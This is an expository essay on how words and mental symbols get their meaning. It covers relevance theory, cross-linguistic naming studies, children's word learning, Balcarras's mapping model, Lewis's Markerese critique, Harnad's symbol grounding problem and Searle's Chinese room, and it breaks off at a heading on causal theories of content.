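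Suppose Mary says "Open the bottle". The word "open" activates a concept of opening, and Peter, who sees a corked bottle, infers that she wants him to pull out the cork. He could also open it by sawing off the bottom, and on some odd occasion that might be what she wants. If she says "Open the washing machine", he will probably open the lid, but if he is a plumber who has come to repair it, he may unscrew the back. No rule for combining "open" with "washing machine" could produce both interpretations from the same words, and Peter could not have memorized everything "open" might mean. Sperber and Wilson conclude that the concept the word activates is the starting point for an inference, in which Peter uses what he knows about the situation to work out the concept Mary has in mind.

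Peter also needs to know when to stop looking for interpretations. Sperber and Wilson argue that listeners look for relevance, which increases with an utterance's effect on their beliefs and decreases with the effort of understanding it. By speaking to Peter, Mary implies that she has something worth his attention. He therefore tries the easiest interpretation first and stops when he reaches one that tells him as much as he could reasonably expect. When she answers his question about the cinema with "I'm tired", the easiest assumption is that tiredness is her reason for not going. Being very slightly tired would be a poor reason, so he takes "tired" to mean tired enough to stay at home, and English has no word for exactly that degree of tiredness. If he doubts her, he can reply "You're not that tired!", which accepts that she is tired but disputes how tired.

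Carston (2023), in *The relevance of words and the language/communication divide*, discusses a case in which a stored sense could hardly supply the meaning. Mrs Hansen, who expects her children to stay cheerful, tells her moody son Billy that Joey Wilson next door is "more of a Hansen" than he is. Billy has no stored sense of "Hansen" that covers cheerful neighbours, so he has to construct one from what he knows about his family. Other senses begin this way and become established through use, as "drink" did for alcoholic drinks. This is compatible with the evidence that an ambiguous word briefly activates several stored senses, because a listener can retrieve those automatically and still have to infer a meaning when none of them fits.

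A defender of the code model can reply that "open" has one very general meaning, and that pulling out a cork and unscrewing a panel are two ways of doing the same thing. Similarly, a guest invited to "come to dinner" may come by bus or on foot, and nobody thinks "come" has a separate sense for each. On this account, Peter decodes the same concept whether or not he is a plumber, and infers only how Mary would like him to proceed. The defender can add that speakers could usually spell out anything more specific. For example, Mary could have said that she was too tired to want to go to the cinema. Inference would then save people time, but it would not let them communicate anything they could not have put into words.

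This reply seems right about "open". The washing machine example shows that Peter has to work out what to do, but not that Mary has a separate concept for each way of opening things. The reply is less convincing about "tired", because Peter treats the degree of tiredness as part of what Mary told him. A defender could say that context completes the meaning of "tired", just as it settles whether "my book" means the book I own or the one I wrote. But then inference already helps determine the literal meaning, and this defence does not work for "Hansen".

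Sperber and Wilson also answer the point about spelling things out. Someone can have a single concept of a bachelor even though the phrase "unmarried man" is available, so an equivalent phrase does not show that a speaker lacks a concept of her own. Sometimes there is no equivalent phrase. If Mary says "I'm tired!" to Peter halfway round an Italian museum, she may be suggesting that they leave soon, that they skip the cathedral afterwards, or that Peter admit he is tired too. She need not have decided which of these she means.

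Still, having a word for a concept makes it easier to communicate. The English word "beverage" covers both beer and soda, while Chinese has one word for alcoholic drinks (*jiǔ*), another for soft drinks (*yǐnliào*) and no common word for both. *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication* compares English and Chinese categories of this kind and finds that missing words do limit communication. This suggests that listeners can't always easily infer a concept from the words available.

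### Jars, bottles and *frascos*

In 1999 Barbara Malt and colleagues compared how speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese named photographs of 60 household containers. The table counts each container under the name most speakers of the language gave it.

| Language | Different names | Most common name | Containers with that name |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | *jar* | 19 |
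| Spanish | 15 | *frasco* | 28 |
| Chinese | 5 | *píng* | 40 |

English speakers called 16 of the containers bottles, while Spanish speakers divided the same 16 among seven names. The researchers also had speakers of each language sort the photographs into piles by physical similarity, by similarity of function and by overall similarity. The three groups agreed much more closely in their sorting than in their naming, so they seem to have noticed much the same similarities and differences.

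A child cannot learn "bottle" just by finding the English label for a category that is obvious to everyone. According to *Native-likeness in second language lexical categorization reflects individual language history*, no single feature picks out the bottles in Malt's set. They are typically cylindrical, made of plastic or glass, and used for liquids, and English speakers weigh these features together. Children keep adjusting the boundaries between such words until at least age 14.

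The number of concepts is harder to determine. A Chinese speaker who calls both a jar and a bottle *píng* may have two concepts and one word, or she may have one broad concept and see that the objects differ, as with the two reds. Sorting photographs cannot distinguish these possibilities. Containers may also be a fairly easy case. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) finds that words for concrete things translate more faithfully than abstract words.

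### How many concepts of a finch?

People who speak the same language may also differ in the concepts they attach to a word. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 Americans to compare either animals or politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about a single animal or politician, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Every question appeared twice so that the researchers could separate real differences from careless answers. Participants also guessed how many out of 100 other people would agree with them.

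They gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. But two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The model adds a group only if doing so explains the answers well enough to justify the extra complexity. With about 90 people for each word, they found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician.

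To estimate how many groups there are in the wider population, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. Many species seen only once suggest that many more remain unseen. In its basic form, the estimate is

S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of groups found among n people, f₁ is the number of groups with only one member and f₂ is the number with exactly two. Suppose 100 people fall into ten groups, four with one member and two with two members. The formula adds 0.99 × 16 / 4, or about four unseen groups, for a total of 14. Marti and colleagues used a refined version and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of their meaning. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was between 14% and 70% for the animals, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

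People were largely unaware of this. They tended to guess that about two thirds of others would agree with them, almost regardless of how many actually did. Most thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody shared their answer. Their guesses clearly rose only on questions where more than about 80% agreed.

In a second experiment, 1,000 other people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, and the results showed similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful.

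The evidence for at least ten concepts of a finch shows that people's concepts differ a good deal, if a concept includes everything that someone uses to compare things and draw inferences. It does not show that people apply the word "finch" to different birds. Two people can disagree about whether seals are graceful and still call exactly the same animals seals. They may only have different ideas of grace, as Marti and colleagues acknowledge. However, the questions covered only ten animals, so a longer test might well have found more groups.

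People might sometimes disagree because a case is borderline, not because their concepts differ. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025). They had 253 people adjust the mouths, eyes and other features of cartoon faces to make them as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people rated the emotions in these faces. As expected, they disagreed most about whether the ambiguous faces looked positive or negative. But when they rated how happy a face was, their ratings varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones, so borderline cases do not explain all the variation. However, people answered with a slider, so they may have agreed that a face was happy and differed only over how happy it was.

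Sperber and Wilson think people can communicate without having the same concepts, so none of this would alarm them. Peter might count a state as very slight tiredness when Mary would not call it tiredness at all, and he would still understand her in the museum. They compare a conversation to two people strolling together, who need to coordinate much less closely than people marching in step. That explains why small differences do little harm. But Mary can guide Peter to what she means only if his concepts are already fairly close to hers, and how they came to be close still needs an explanation.

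### Picking a meaning for a new word

A child who hears "cow" while looking at a cow could take the word to mean the animal, its colour, its legs or the act of chewing. (The philosopher W. V. Quine based a famous argument about translation on this problem.) Yet children often learn something from a single example. In 1978 Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett had a nursery teacher ask three- and four-year-olds for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". The "chromium" tray was olive green. Weeks later, many of the children still knew that "chromium" was a colour word, though few had firmly learned that it meant olive green.

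Experiments suggest that children favour some candidate meanings from the start. In 1984, Ellen Markman and Jean Hutchinson showed four- and five-year-olds a picture of something, such as a cow, and asked them to find another one like it. The children could choose something of the same kind, such as a pig, or something that goes with it, such as milk. They chose the thing of the same kind only 25% of the time. When the experimenters gave the cow a made-up name and asked for another one with that name, the figure rose to 65%. The children evidently expected a word to apply to things of one kind, even though they otherwise preferred to match things that go together.

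Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones found in 1988 that young children extend a new name more readily to objects of the same shape than to objects of the same size or texture. Deborah Kemler Nelson and colleagues showed that four-year-olds name an unfamiliar tool by its function, even when its appearance suggests a different name, if that function explains why the tool has the parts it does.

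Children also use evidence about the speaker. Dare Baldwin found that when an adult names a toy while looking into a bucket, infants of about 18 months attach the name to the toy in the bucket, even when they are looking at a different toy themselves. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum showed in 2007 that the choice of examples matters too. Learners who are shown one Dalmatian with a new name may well apply the name to other dogs, but if they are shown three Dalmatians, they mostly restrict it to Dalmatians, as if they reasoned that a speaker who meant dogs in general would probably not have picked three of the same breed.

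Researchers disagree about how many candidate meanings a learner keeps in mind for a new word. Linda Smith and Chen Yu showed infants two objects at a time while they heard two new words, so no single trial revealed which word went with which object. The infants still learned some pairs, apparently by tracking which words and objects appeared together. Tamara Medina and colleagues had adults guess a missing word from silent clips of parents talking to toddlers, and concluded that learners hold on to one guess until it fails. Both accounts can be true in different situations, and both assume that the learner starts with a short list of candidates.

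### Categories before words

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) proposes that people form similar categories before they learn the words for them. The argument is that children need only a handful of examples to learn a word, but would need far more if a word could stand for any way of dividing what they see into two groups. If a child's view of the world at any moment were an image of a million bits, there would be 2^1,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to divide them. An example labelled "cow" or "not cow" supplies at most one bit of information, so the child would need about 2^1,000,000 examples to learn the word, which is far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

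They propose that a child first notices, without words, that the things around her fall into clusters. An adult who says "cow" then only has to label a cluster the child already has. The discussion below the essay includes the example of a toddler who sees someone point to a cow and say "cow", then points to a different cow and asks "Cow?"

This would explain communication only if different minds find the same clusters. Wentworth and Lorell give three conditions under which they would, at least approximately:

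- The two minds make the same predictions about new cases.
- Once someone knows which cluster a thing belongs to, its features give no further information about one another. If she knows that an animal is a cow, the length of its tail tells her nothing more about its horns.
- She could still identify the cluster if any one feature were missing.

One test used a well-known set of measurements of about 150 iris flowers, giving the length and width of two parts of each. Two runs of the same clustering program, called Alice and Bob, started from different points and each gave every flower a label. Knowing Bob's label for a flower reduced the uncertainty about Alice's label from 1.57 bits to 0.22 bits, or by about 86%.

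That test is very easy because Alice and Bob were the same program, with the same flowers and the same four measurements, whereas two people might attend to different features. Wentworth and Lorell admit this, and say they do not know how to handle minds whose predictions agree only roughly. They sketch an extension in which a noun such as "teacup" labels a cluster of shapes and a verb labels a cluster of movements, but it does not cover adjectives or things that change shape.

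One commenter objected that their argument does not show that words have few possible meanings. If a friend from Earth suggests meeting on "the moon", nobody considers every moon in the galaxy, although the friend could have named any of them with more effort. Likewise, children and adults might be able to attach words to an immense range of concepts but share a strong sense of which ones are likely. The commenter accepted that there must be few likely candidates. This version improves on the original argument and fits the experiments better, since children's preferences for shape and kind are tendencies that evidence can override.

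Malt's results support part of the proposal, because speakers of three languages had similar views of which containers were alike. But their words did not match those similarities closely, so a child with the right clusters would still have to learn how her language divides up containers. The proposal is therefore more convincing for "cow" than for "bottle". Cows differ from other familiar animals in many ways, so a single example may be enough to learn the word. Bottles have no clear boundary with jars and jugs, and children take years to sort them out. The proposal is also consistent with the differences that Marti and colleagues found. A toddler and her father may disagree about whether a cow is more like a horse or a goat, and still point to the same animals when they say "cow".

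## What linking a symbol to a word explains, and why it does not fix meaning

A toddler who has learned what "cow" applies to can also understand sentences she has never heard, such as "The cow is in the kitchen". Links between single words and concepts do not explain this by themselves, but links combined with grammar might. If so, they explain a large part of understanding a language, but it does not follow that they give words and symbols their meaning.

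### Understanding by translating

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer proposed an explanation of this kind in 1987, and Balcarras (2023), in *Is meaning cognized?*, defends a version of it that he calls the mapping model. On this model, people understand an English sentence by translating it into mentalese, the language they think in. The translation follows a function, f, that pairs each English sentence with a mentalese one. Balcarras makes two assumptions about f:

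- A machine could compute f from the form of the sentences alone, that is, from which symbols occur in them and in what order.
- If an English sentence means that p, then its mentalese partner also means that p.

The mechanism can build long translations from short ones. To translate two sentences joined by "and", it translates each of them and joins the results with the mentalese symbol AND:

f(S and T) = f(S) AND f(T)

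With enough rules like this, a finite mechanism can handle an unlimited number of sentences. The household robot computes its own very small f, with three words and one grammar rule.

Suppose John hears someone say "Goats eat cans". Below, capital letters stand for words of mentalese. To think about the English sentence itself, John needs a mentalese name for it, and N is that name.

1. John comes to believe that someone has uttered "Goats eat cans". A mentalese sentence containing N is now in his belief box.
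2. His mind computes f for N. The result is GOATS EAT CANS.
3. His mind follows a rule that Balcarras calls Map. If a sentence in the belief box contains the name of an English sentence, and f pairs that English sentence with the mentalese sentence σ, the rule is to write the name followed by MEANS THAT σ. So his mind writes N MEANS THAT GOATS EAT CANS.
4. John now believes that "Goats eat cans" means that goats eat cans.

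A German speaker who knew no English would learn something if a friend told her the belief in step 4 in German, even though it looks trivial when someone reports it in English. John has not come to believe that goats eat cans. He knows what the sentence means and can still doubt it.

Balcarras also describes a variant in which step 3 puts only GOATS EAT CANS into a separate "comprehension box". John still needs to believe that someone has uttered the sentence, but he no longer needs a thought about what it means. This variant probably fits toddlers better, since they seem to understand many sentences before they think about what sentences mean.

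### Translation or a hidden theory of meaning

Balcarras's opponents think speakers tacitly know a theory of meaning for their language, a view he calls cognitivism. According to John's theory, "goats" applies to goats, "cans" applies to cans, and "eat" applies to two things when the first eats the second. The theory also has rules for combining words, so John can work out what "Goats eat cans" means without noticing. He could not state the theory, just as he could not state most of the grammar he follows.

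Either view explains why people who understand "Goats eat cans and clothes" also understand "Goats eat cans". Balcarras prefers the mapping model because of fragments such as "which is empty" and "snake next to him". A theory of meaning for English would cover fragments as well as whole sentences, so people who knew such a theory should understand both equally easily, but Balcarras thinks they struggle with the fragments. A cognitivist could add a mechanism that accepts only whole sentences, but that mechanism would do everything the mapping model needs, making the tacit theory unnecessary.

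This argument is not very convincing. "Snake next to him" seems easy to understand, and the priming experiments suggest that a single word activates a concept within a fraction of a second. Balcarras could reply that activating a concept is not the same as forming a belief about what a word means. Still, the experiments make it likely that the mechanism takes in single words as well as sentences.

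Balcarras gives better answers to the objections to his own model. Noam Chomsky pointed out that people also see what follows from a sentence, for example that "Tom chased Bill" entails "Tom followed Bill with a certain intention". A cognitivist can say that the tacit theory reveals the logical structure of both sentences. Balcarras answers that John understands each sentence by translating it, and sees the connection because he knows what chasing involves. Someone who speaks only German also knows what chasing involves, so this knowledge does not depend on a theory of meaning for English.

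The philosopher Robert Matthews doubted that anything could translate correctly by form alone. He held that a mechanism that pairs every sentence with the right meaning is already a working version of a theory of meaning. Balcarras replies that many theories agree about the meanings of whole sentences but disagree widely about the meanings of their parts. Someone who computes f cannot tacitly know all of these theories, and nothing about f picks out one of them. He also says a device could translate English into French by manipulating symbols, and suggests that Google Translate may already be one. Digital computers work on the form of their inputs, so good machine translation strongly supports him here. He concedes to Matthews that any mechanism for f would have much of the structure of a theory of meaning, so the two views are closer than they first appear.

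Words such as "I" are harder to handle. If John hears Barack Obama say "I tweet" and follows Map, he will write that the sentence means that I tweet, but John's "I" refers to John. Balcarras suggests that the mind could first replace "I" with "the speaker", again by form alone, and then use what John knows about who is speaking. He adds that a tacit theory of meaning would not tell John who is speaking either. That is a fair answer, and f would in any case give Peter only a starting point when Mary says "I'm tired".

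The mapping model also does not explain what makes John's belief about the sentence reasonable as well as true. The philosophers Ernest Lepore and Elizabeth Fricker have both made this point. Balcarras accepts it but says that he set out to explain only how people form true beliefs about meaning, and that cognitivism has the same gap.

Neither side explains why John's symbols mean what they do. Balcarras assumes that the sentences in the belief box have content. The cognitivist has to assume something similar, because a brain that stores the information that "goats" applies to goats must store it in some symbol or state that is itself about goats.

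### Why translation is not the source of meaning

The mapping model may therefore be entirely right about how people understand sentences and still leave the question of meaning where it was. The reason is a short argument:

1. Translation can carry meaning from one language to another only if one of them already has it.
2. A machine can run f without any access to what the sentences of either language are about.
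3. So running f cannot be what gives the sentences of either language their meaning in the first place.

Balcarras's second assumption about f is that if an English sentence means that p, its partner also means that p. This helps show why the first premise is true. If no English sentence meant anything, the "if" part would never hold, so any pairing would satisfy the condition, including one that paired "Goats eat cans" with a random string. A translation can therefore be correct only if there is already some meaning to preserve.

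Comparing f with another function answers the objection that the second premise proves little because a machine might produce meaning without any access to meaning, just as a kidney cleans blood without any access to facts about blood. The other function works exactly like f except that it reverses subject and object, so that "Goats eat cans" becomes CANS EAT GOATS. A machine can compute it just as easily. We would call it a bad translation because GOATS is about goats, CANS is about cans, and the first place in an EAT sentence belongs to the eater. If the first place in mentalese belonged to the thing eaten, the reversed function would be correct and f would be wrong. The machinery would be the same either way, so it cannot be what makes one of them correct.

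The argument allows that links could contribute to meaning in some ways. A naval officer can give a flag a meaning by entering it in a code book next to the words "This ship needs a doctor." The link supplies the flag's meaning, which is derived from the meaning the words already had. Links between English and mentalese could work like this in either direction. The argument is also compatible with the view that meaning comes from a much larger pattern of relations among symbols, of which f would be only a small part.

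The philosopher David Lewis made a similar complaint about the linguistics of the 1960s, in which Jerrold Katz and Paul Postal had described the meanings of sentences using "semantic markers". Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, points out that these markers are just more symbols, belonging to an artificial language that he names Markerese. Someone could translate English sentences into Markerese perfectly without knowing the conditions under which any of them would be true. He writes that "Translation into Latin might serve as well", except that Markerese might be tidier. He thinks the method appeals partly because it needs only a finite stock of symbols and rules, but for the same reason it leaves out the relation between symbols and things that are not symbols.

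Lewis instead starts from what a sentence's meaning does, which is to determine whether the sentence is true in a given situation. He therefore models most of a sentence's meaning as a function that takes a possible state of the world, a time, a place, a speaker and a few other details, and returns "true" or "false". For "Tib is on Mat", the function returns "true" for situations in which the cat is on the doormat. This differs from the function f, which maps sentences to sentences.

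Lewis also writes his theory in symbols, as a defender of Markerese could point out, but he uses them to talk about cats and doormats, and his readers can follow him because they already understand English. Lewis separates the task of describing the possible ways of associating symbols with the world from the task of saying what makes one of these the language that a particular person or population uses. *General Semantics* is almost entirely about the first task, but the robot's symbols raise the second, since we could assign many functions to G19(G17, G18) and want to know what makes one of them right.

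Lewis's objection applies to anyone who offers translation into Markerese as an explanation of what meaning is. It does not count against the mapping model as an account of understanding, because Lewis accepts that the translation would be useful to someone already competent in Markerese, and on the mapping model John is in that position with mentalese.

Adding more languages does not help. If English gets its meaning from mentalese, mentalese might get its meaning from a deeper code in the brain, and that code from another. However long the chain is, every translation in it could be perfect without any of the languages having a meaning to pass on. A circle, in which English and mentalese get their meanings from each other, does not help either, because depending on each other does not by itself give either language a meaning.

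### A dictionary and a key

Adding more links, even a rich set of definitions, does not give a word its meaning. Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* illustrates this with someone who tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Whenever she looks up a string of characters, she finds only more characters. Even if the dictionary defines every word in the language, she never learns what any of them means.

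In the easier version of the example, she already speaks another language. Harnad thinks her task would be very hard but perhaps not hopeless, since people have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes. They succeeded because they already had a first language and knew a good deal about the world. In the harder version, she must learn a *first* language from the dictionary alone, which Harnad thinks is impossible. He compares her position in this version to that of a mind consisting only of symbols and rules for handling them.

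The *symbol grounding problem* is Harnad's question of how the meaning of symbols could belong to the system itself, rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Fodor's answer was that the system must be connected to the world in the right way. Harnad objects that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining how minds work. His own solution ties a basic set of symbols to categories that the system learns to pick out with its senses.

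The dictionary example is persuasive, but it directly shows only that the learner cannot find out what the Chinese words mean, not that they lack meaning. The words do mean something, because Chinese speakers use them. To reach Harnad's conclusion, we also have to remove the speakers from the example. This is reasonable for the symbols in a brain, because nobody uses those symbols the way Chinese speakers use words.

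A bilingual key seems to do what the dictionary cannot. Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. On its own, the encyclopaedia is almost useless. Then someone finds a short text in both Linear A and English, just enough to work out how to translate the language. The encyclopaedia has not changed, but readers can now use it to learn about the whole world.

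It would be easy to conclude that the key contains the meaning. Armstrong explains why it does not. Let g_A be the function that takes things in the world to the writer's words, and g_B the function that takes the same things to the reader's words. The key then gives

g_B ∘ g_A⁻¹

which means going from the writer's word back to the thing and then forward to the reader's word. For instance, if the writer's sign for goats is A7, the route runs from A7 to goats and from goats to "goat". But all that appears in the key is A7 next to "goat". An English reader can use this because she already knows what "goat" is about. Someone who could read neither language would learn only that one unknown mark goes with another. She could translate the entire encyclopaedia into English and know no more about goats than before.

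Armstrong adds a second encyclopaedia, generated by a random process. It contains as much information as the first, in the technical sense of how much it takes to specify the text, but it has no short key. Any key that turned it into a true account of the world would itself have to contain the facts about the world. The real encyclopaedia has a short key only because its writer and readers had each connected their words to the same world.

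Armstrong also gives an example of how patterns within a text can be good evidence of what its words are about. Suppose a reader suspects that "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and that "snark" means fur. If the text implies that there is nearly always snark where there is gavagai, "gavagai" probably means a rabbit. If there is almost never any snark, a meal is more likely. But the reader starts with a short list of candidates and already knows what rabbits, meals and fur are. A rich enough pattern might settle the meaning without this help, but the example does not show that it would.

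### Good answers without understanding

Harnad's learner never succeeds, so it is easy to agree that she does not understand Chinese. In John Searle's "Chinese room", the symbol-handling works perfectly. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to Roger Schank's programs at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger answer that he did not, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give the same answer using stored information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle calls "strong AI" thought that such a program literally understood the story.

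Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch and then a third, with rules in English for matching the characters by shape and handing certain characters back. He doesn't know that the first batch contains background information, the second is a story and the third contains questions about it, or that the characters he hands back are the answers. He eventually does this so well that people outside cannot distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and none of the Chinese ones. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because he is running one and does not understand the Chinese.

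A Chinese–English key would let him translate the stories into a language he understands, but a key from Chinese to Linear A, an undeciphered script, would only give him more shapes to match.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six replies to Searle, all of which he discussed in his original paper. According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rules and the stored characters, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

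Searle's answer is inadequate because a system inside a person may do or know things that the person might not. For example, part of John's brain works out distances from small differences between the images in his two eyes, though John may have no idea how to do such a calculation. Searle has a better point when he compares the two systems in the man's head. The English system includes the knowledge that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. In the Chinese system, one squiggle follows another, and nothing in Searle's description connects any squiggle with a hamburger. Anyone who thinks that the Chinese system understands the story needs to explain how that connection is made.

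Supporters of the *robot reply* try to connect the symbols to things by putting the program in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that hamburgers can affect its symbols and its symbols can affect what it does to hamburgers. Searle first notes that adding something to the program concedes his main point. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he does not know this and is still only matching shapes.

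This second answer works only if the systems reply has already failed. The man inside the robot cannot notice how its symbols are connected to the world, so his ignorance is weak evidence about whether the connection gives them meaning. The robot reply is therefore the most promising of the six as an account of meaning, although it does not settle which connections would matter.

The remaining replies have less to do with meaning. In the *brain simulator reply*, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man doing the same with water pipes and valves, and says that this copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding. In the *combination reply*, this simulation runs in a robot that behaves just like a person. Searle agrees that we would naturally credit the robot with a mind, but only until we learned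 that a formal program explained its behaviour. The *other minds reply* is that we judge other people by their behaviour too. Searle answers that he is asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. The *many mansions reply* is that engineers may one day build machines with whatever causal powers the brain has. Searle accepts this, but says that it no longer defends the claim that running the right program is enough.

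Searle thinks people understand because their brains have the right biological powers, which other materials might also have. But neither this view nor his arguments against strong AI explain how those powers make one mental state about hamburgers and another about restaurants.

### Renaming the symbols and relabelling the robot

A reader can also put meaning into a system without noticing. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and he is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott advised him to call it G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did part of the work of understanding, or to name it after what it does, such as finding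 where paths through a network meet. According to *wishful mnemonics* (2023), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later used McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" for a common fallacy in thinking about AI.

McDermott's test is just as useful in philosophy. In the example of John, GOATS EAT CANS seems as if it must be about goats because the capital letters spell English words. We could rename it G42(G40, G41) without changing anything in John's head or in the rule he follows, and it would then be much more obvious that something has to make G40 about goats. The test only removes a bad reason for thinking that this question has already been answered. It does not show that G40 lacks meaning, since a neuron would look equally meaningless if a scientist labelled it G0034.

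The household robot's symbols already have arbitrary names, but its table still links them to English words. Changing those links shows how much depends on them. The robot has stored the thought G19(G17, G18), and its table links "Tib" to G17 and "Mat" to G18. We add a rule of reasoning that the robot will not store G19(Y, X) if it has stored G19(X, Y). Now suppose that someone either swaps "Tib" and "Mat" in both the spelling and sound columns or deletes all the words from the table.

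| | Original words | Words swapped | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot reports its stored thought | "Tib is on Mat" | "Mat is on Tib" | It says nothing |
| It hears "Tib is on Mat" | G19(G17, G18), which it has already stored | G19(G18, G17), which it will not store | No symbol becomes active |
| It applies the rule to its stored thought | It excludes G19(G18, G17) | It excludes G19(G18, G17) | It excludes G19(G18, G17) |

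The robot's speech changes, but its reasoning does not. With the words swapped, it reports that the doormat is on the cat and disagrees with anyone who says the cat is on the doormat. With the words deleted, it can't speak or understand language, but it still draws the same conclusion from its stored thought. The people with severe aphasia who could still do arithmetic and work out what others believed were in a somewhat similar position, though they had not lost every word.

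If the robot only repeats sentences, the swap doesn't change even what it says. It hears "Tib is on Mat", turns "Tib" into G18 and "Mat" into G17, then turns them back into the same words and says "Tib is on Mat", as it did before. The family would notice the swap only when the robot expressed a thought formed before the swap, or when something other than words activated its symbols.

We could describe what the robot thinks after the swap in two ways. G17 might still be about Tib, in which case the robot has mixed up two names. Or G17 might now be about the doormat, in which case the robot has the strange belief that the doormat is on the cat. The first description feels more natural, as it would for a woman who had confused the names of two twins. If she watched Anna climb a tree and said "Beth is in the tree", we would correct her use of the names and not her opinion about who was up there.

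But we say this because she is looking at Anna, and so far nothing in the robot's story plays the same part. Its table shows which word goes with G17, and its rule shows which thoughts exclude which others. Both descriptions are compatible with the table and the rule. If the links fixed the meaning, the second description would have to be right, because the swap would have changed what G17 was about, and deleting the words would have left G17 about nothing. Anyone who finds these results hard to believe must think that something else was giving G17 its meaning.

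### Where the meaning could come from

If links only pass meaning on, internal symbols may have meaning first and words may get theirs from the symbols. The word "milk" on a shopping list seems to work this way. This view also fits animals, which apparently have thoughts without having words that could give those thoughts meaning. But then something other than words must give the symbols their meaning. Causal contact with things in the world might do this, or the symbols' relations to one another.

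Alternatively, public words might have meaning first, and a person's symbols might get their meaning from the words they are linked to. This is hard to believe for symbols for everyday things like cats and food. It is more plausible for words such as "quark", which most people pick up from others and could not explain. They rely on experts to settle what the word applies to.

A word and a symbol might also both get their meaning from a third thing. A community's word "cow" and a toddler's concept of a cow might each be about cows because the community and the toddler have separately dealt with the animals. The link would then join a word and a concept whose meanings already matched.

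Finally, a symbol may have no single meaning. Some philosophers argue that one can systematically reassign what all the words of a language refer to without changing which sentences are true. If nothing else favours one assignment over another, there is no fact about whether the robot has confused two names or has come to believe something odd about a doormat.

Different symbols may get their meanings in different ways. A person's symbol for cats might get its meaning from cats she has met, while her symbol for quarks might get its meaning from physicists, even if she has never met one.

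## The view that causal contact with the world fixes meaning

If a person's symbol for cats gets its meaning from cats, the word "cat" can take on that meaning once she links it to the symbol. Jerry Fodor thought that words get their meaning from thoughts, and he spent much of his career trying to explain what kind of contact with cats makes a thought be about cats. Other philosophers have looked to what a symbol is for, or to the thinker's ability to tell cats from other things. All of them have had trouble explaining how someone can be wrong about what is in front of her.

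### Thought first, words second

In *Concepts*, Fodor (1998) first claims that English gets its meaning from the beliefs, desires and intentions people use it to express. He then says that, on balance, he prefers to put it more strongly: "English has no semantics". On his account, learning English is "learning how to associate its sentences with the corresponding thoughts". Someone who knows English knows, for instance, that people standardly use "it's raining" to express the thought that it is raining.

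Fodor thought that English sentences have meanings, but that once we know what thoughts mean and which sentence goes with which thought, a theory of English has no further meanings to explain. This view fits both Balcarras's mapping model, in which John understands "Goats eat cans" by translating it into mentalese, and the household robot, whose entire knowledge of English is a table and one rule.

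In "Language, Thought and Compositionality" (2001), Fodor used the way meanings combine to argue that thought has its meaning before language does. People can understand an unlimited number of sentences and think an unlimited number of thoughts. To explain this, at least one of language and thought must be *compositional*, meaning that the content of a whole depends only on its parts and their arrangement. Fodor held that whichever is compositional has its meaning first, and that English is not compositional. Someone who asks the time and hears "It's three o'clock" understands that it is three in the afternoon, today, where she is, though the sentence doesn't specify the part of the day, the date or the place. A speaker who says "The book is on the table" is thinking of a particular table, but the sentence doesn't specify which one. Fodor concluded that the thought contains what the sentence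 leaves out.

Sperber and Wilson found gaps of the same sort in "I'm tired", but these gaps may not show that English is not compositional. Lewis's functions take a time, a place and a speaker before returning "true" or "false", so words could have fixed meanings that combine by rule, even though what someone says with them also depends on the situation. Thoughts can also be incomplete. A child who has never heard of time zones can think that it is three o'clock even if nothing in her head stands for the zone she lives in.

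A simpler argument that thoughts can have meaning without public language starts from creatures that have no language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, thinking animals seem to have evolved before systems of communication, infants seem to have sophisticated mental representations before they understand speech, and some animals that think may not be social enough to have complex signals. Some thoughts therefore very likely have meaning without help from public words, though others, such as most people's thoughts about quarks, might still need that help. Fodor joked about the opposing view, that public language must have meaning first. He wrote that there was rumoured to be an argument for it, "vaguely Viennese in provenance", but that nobody seemed able to remember how it went.

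### The simple causal theory

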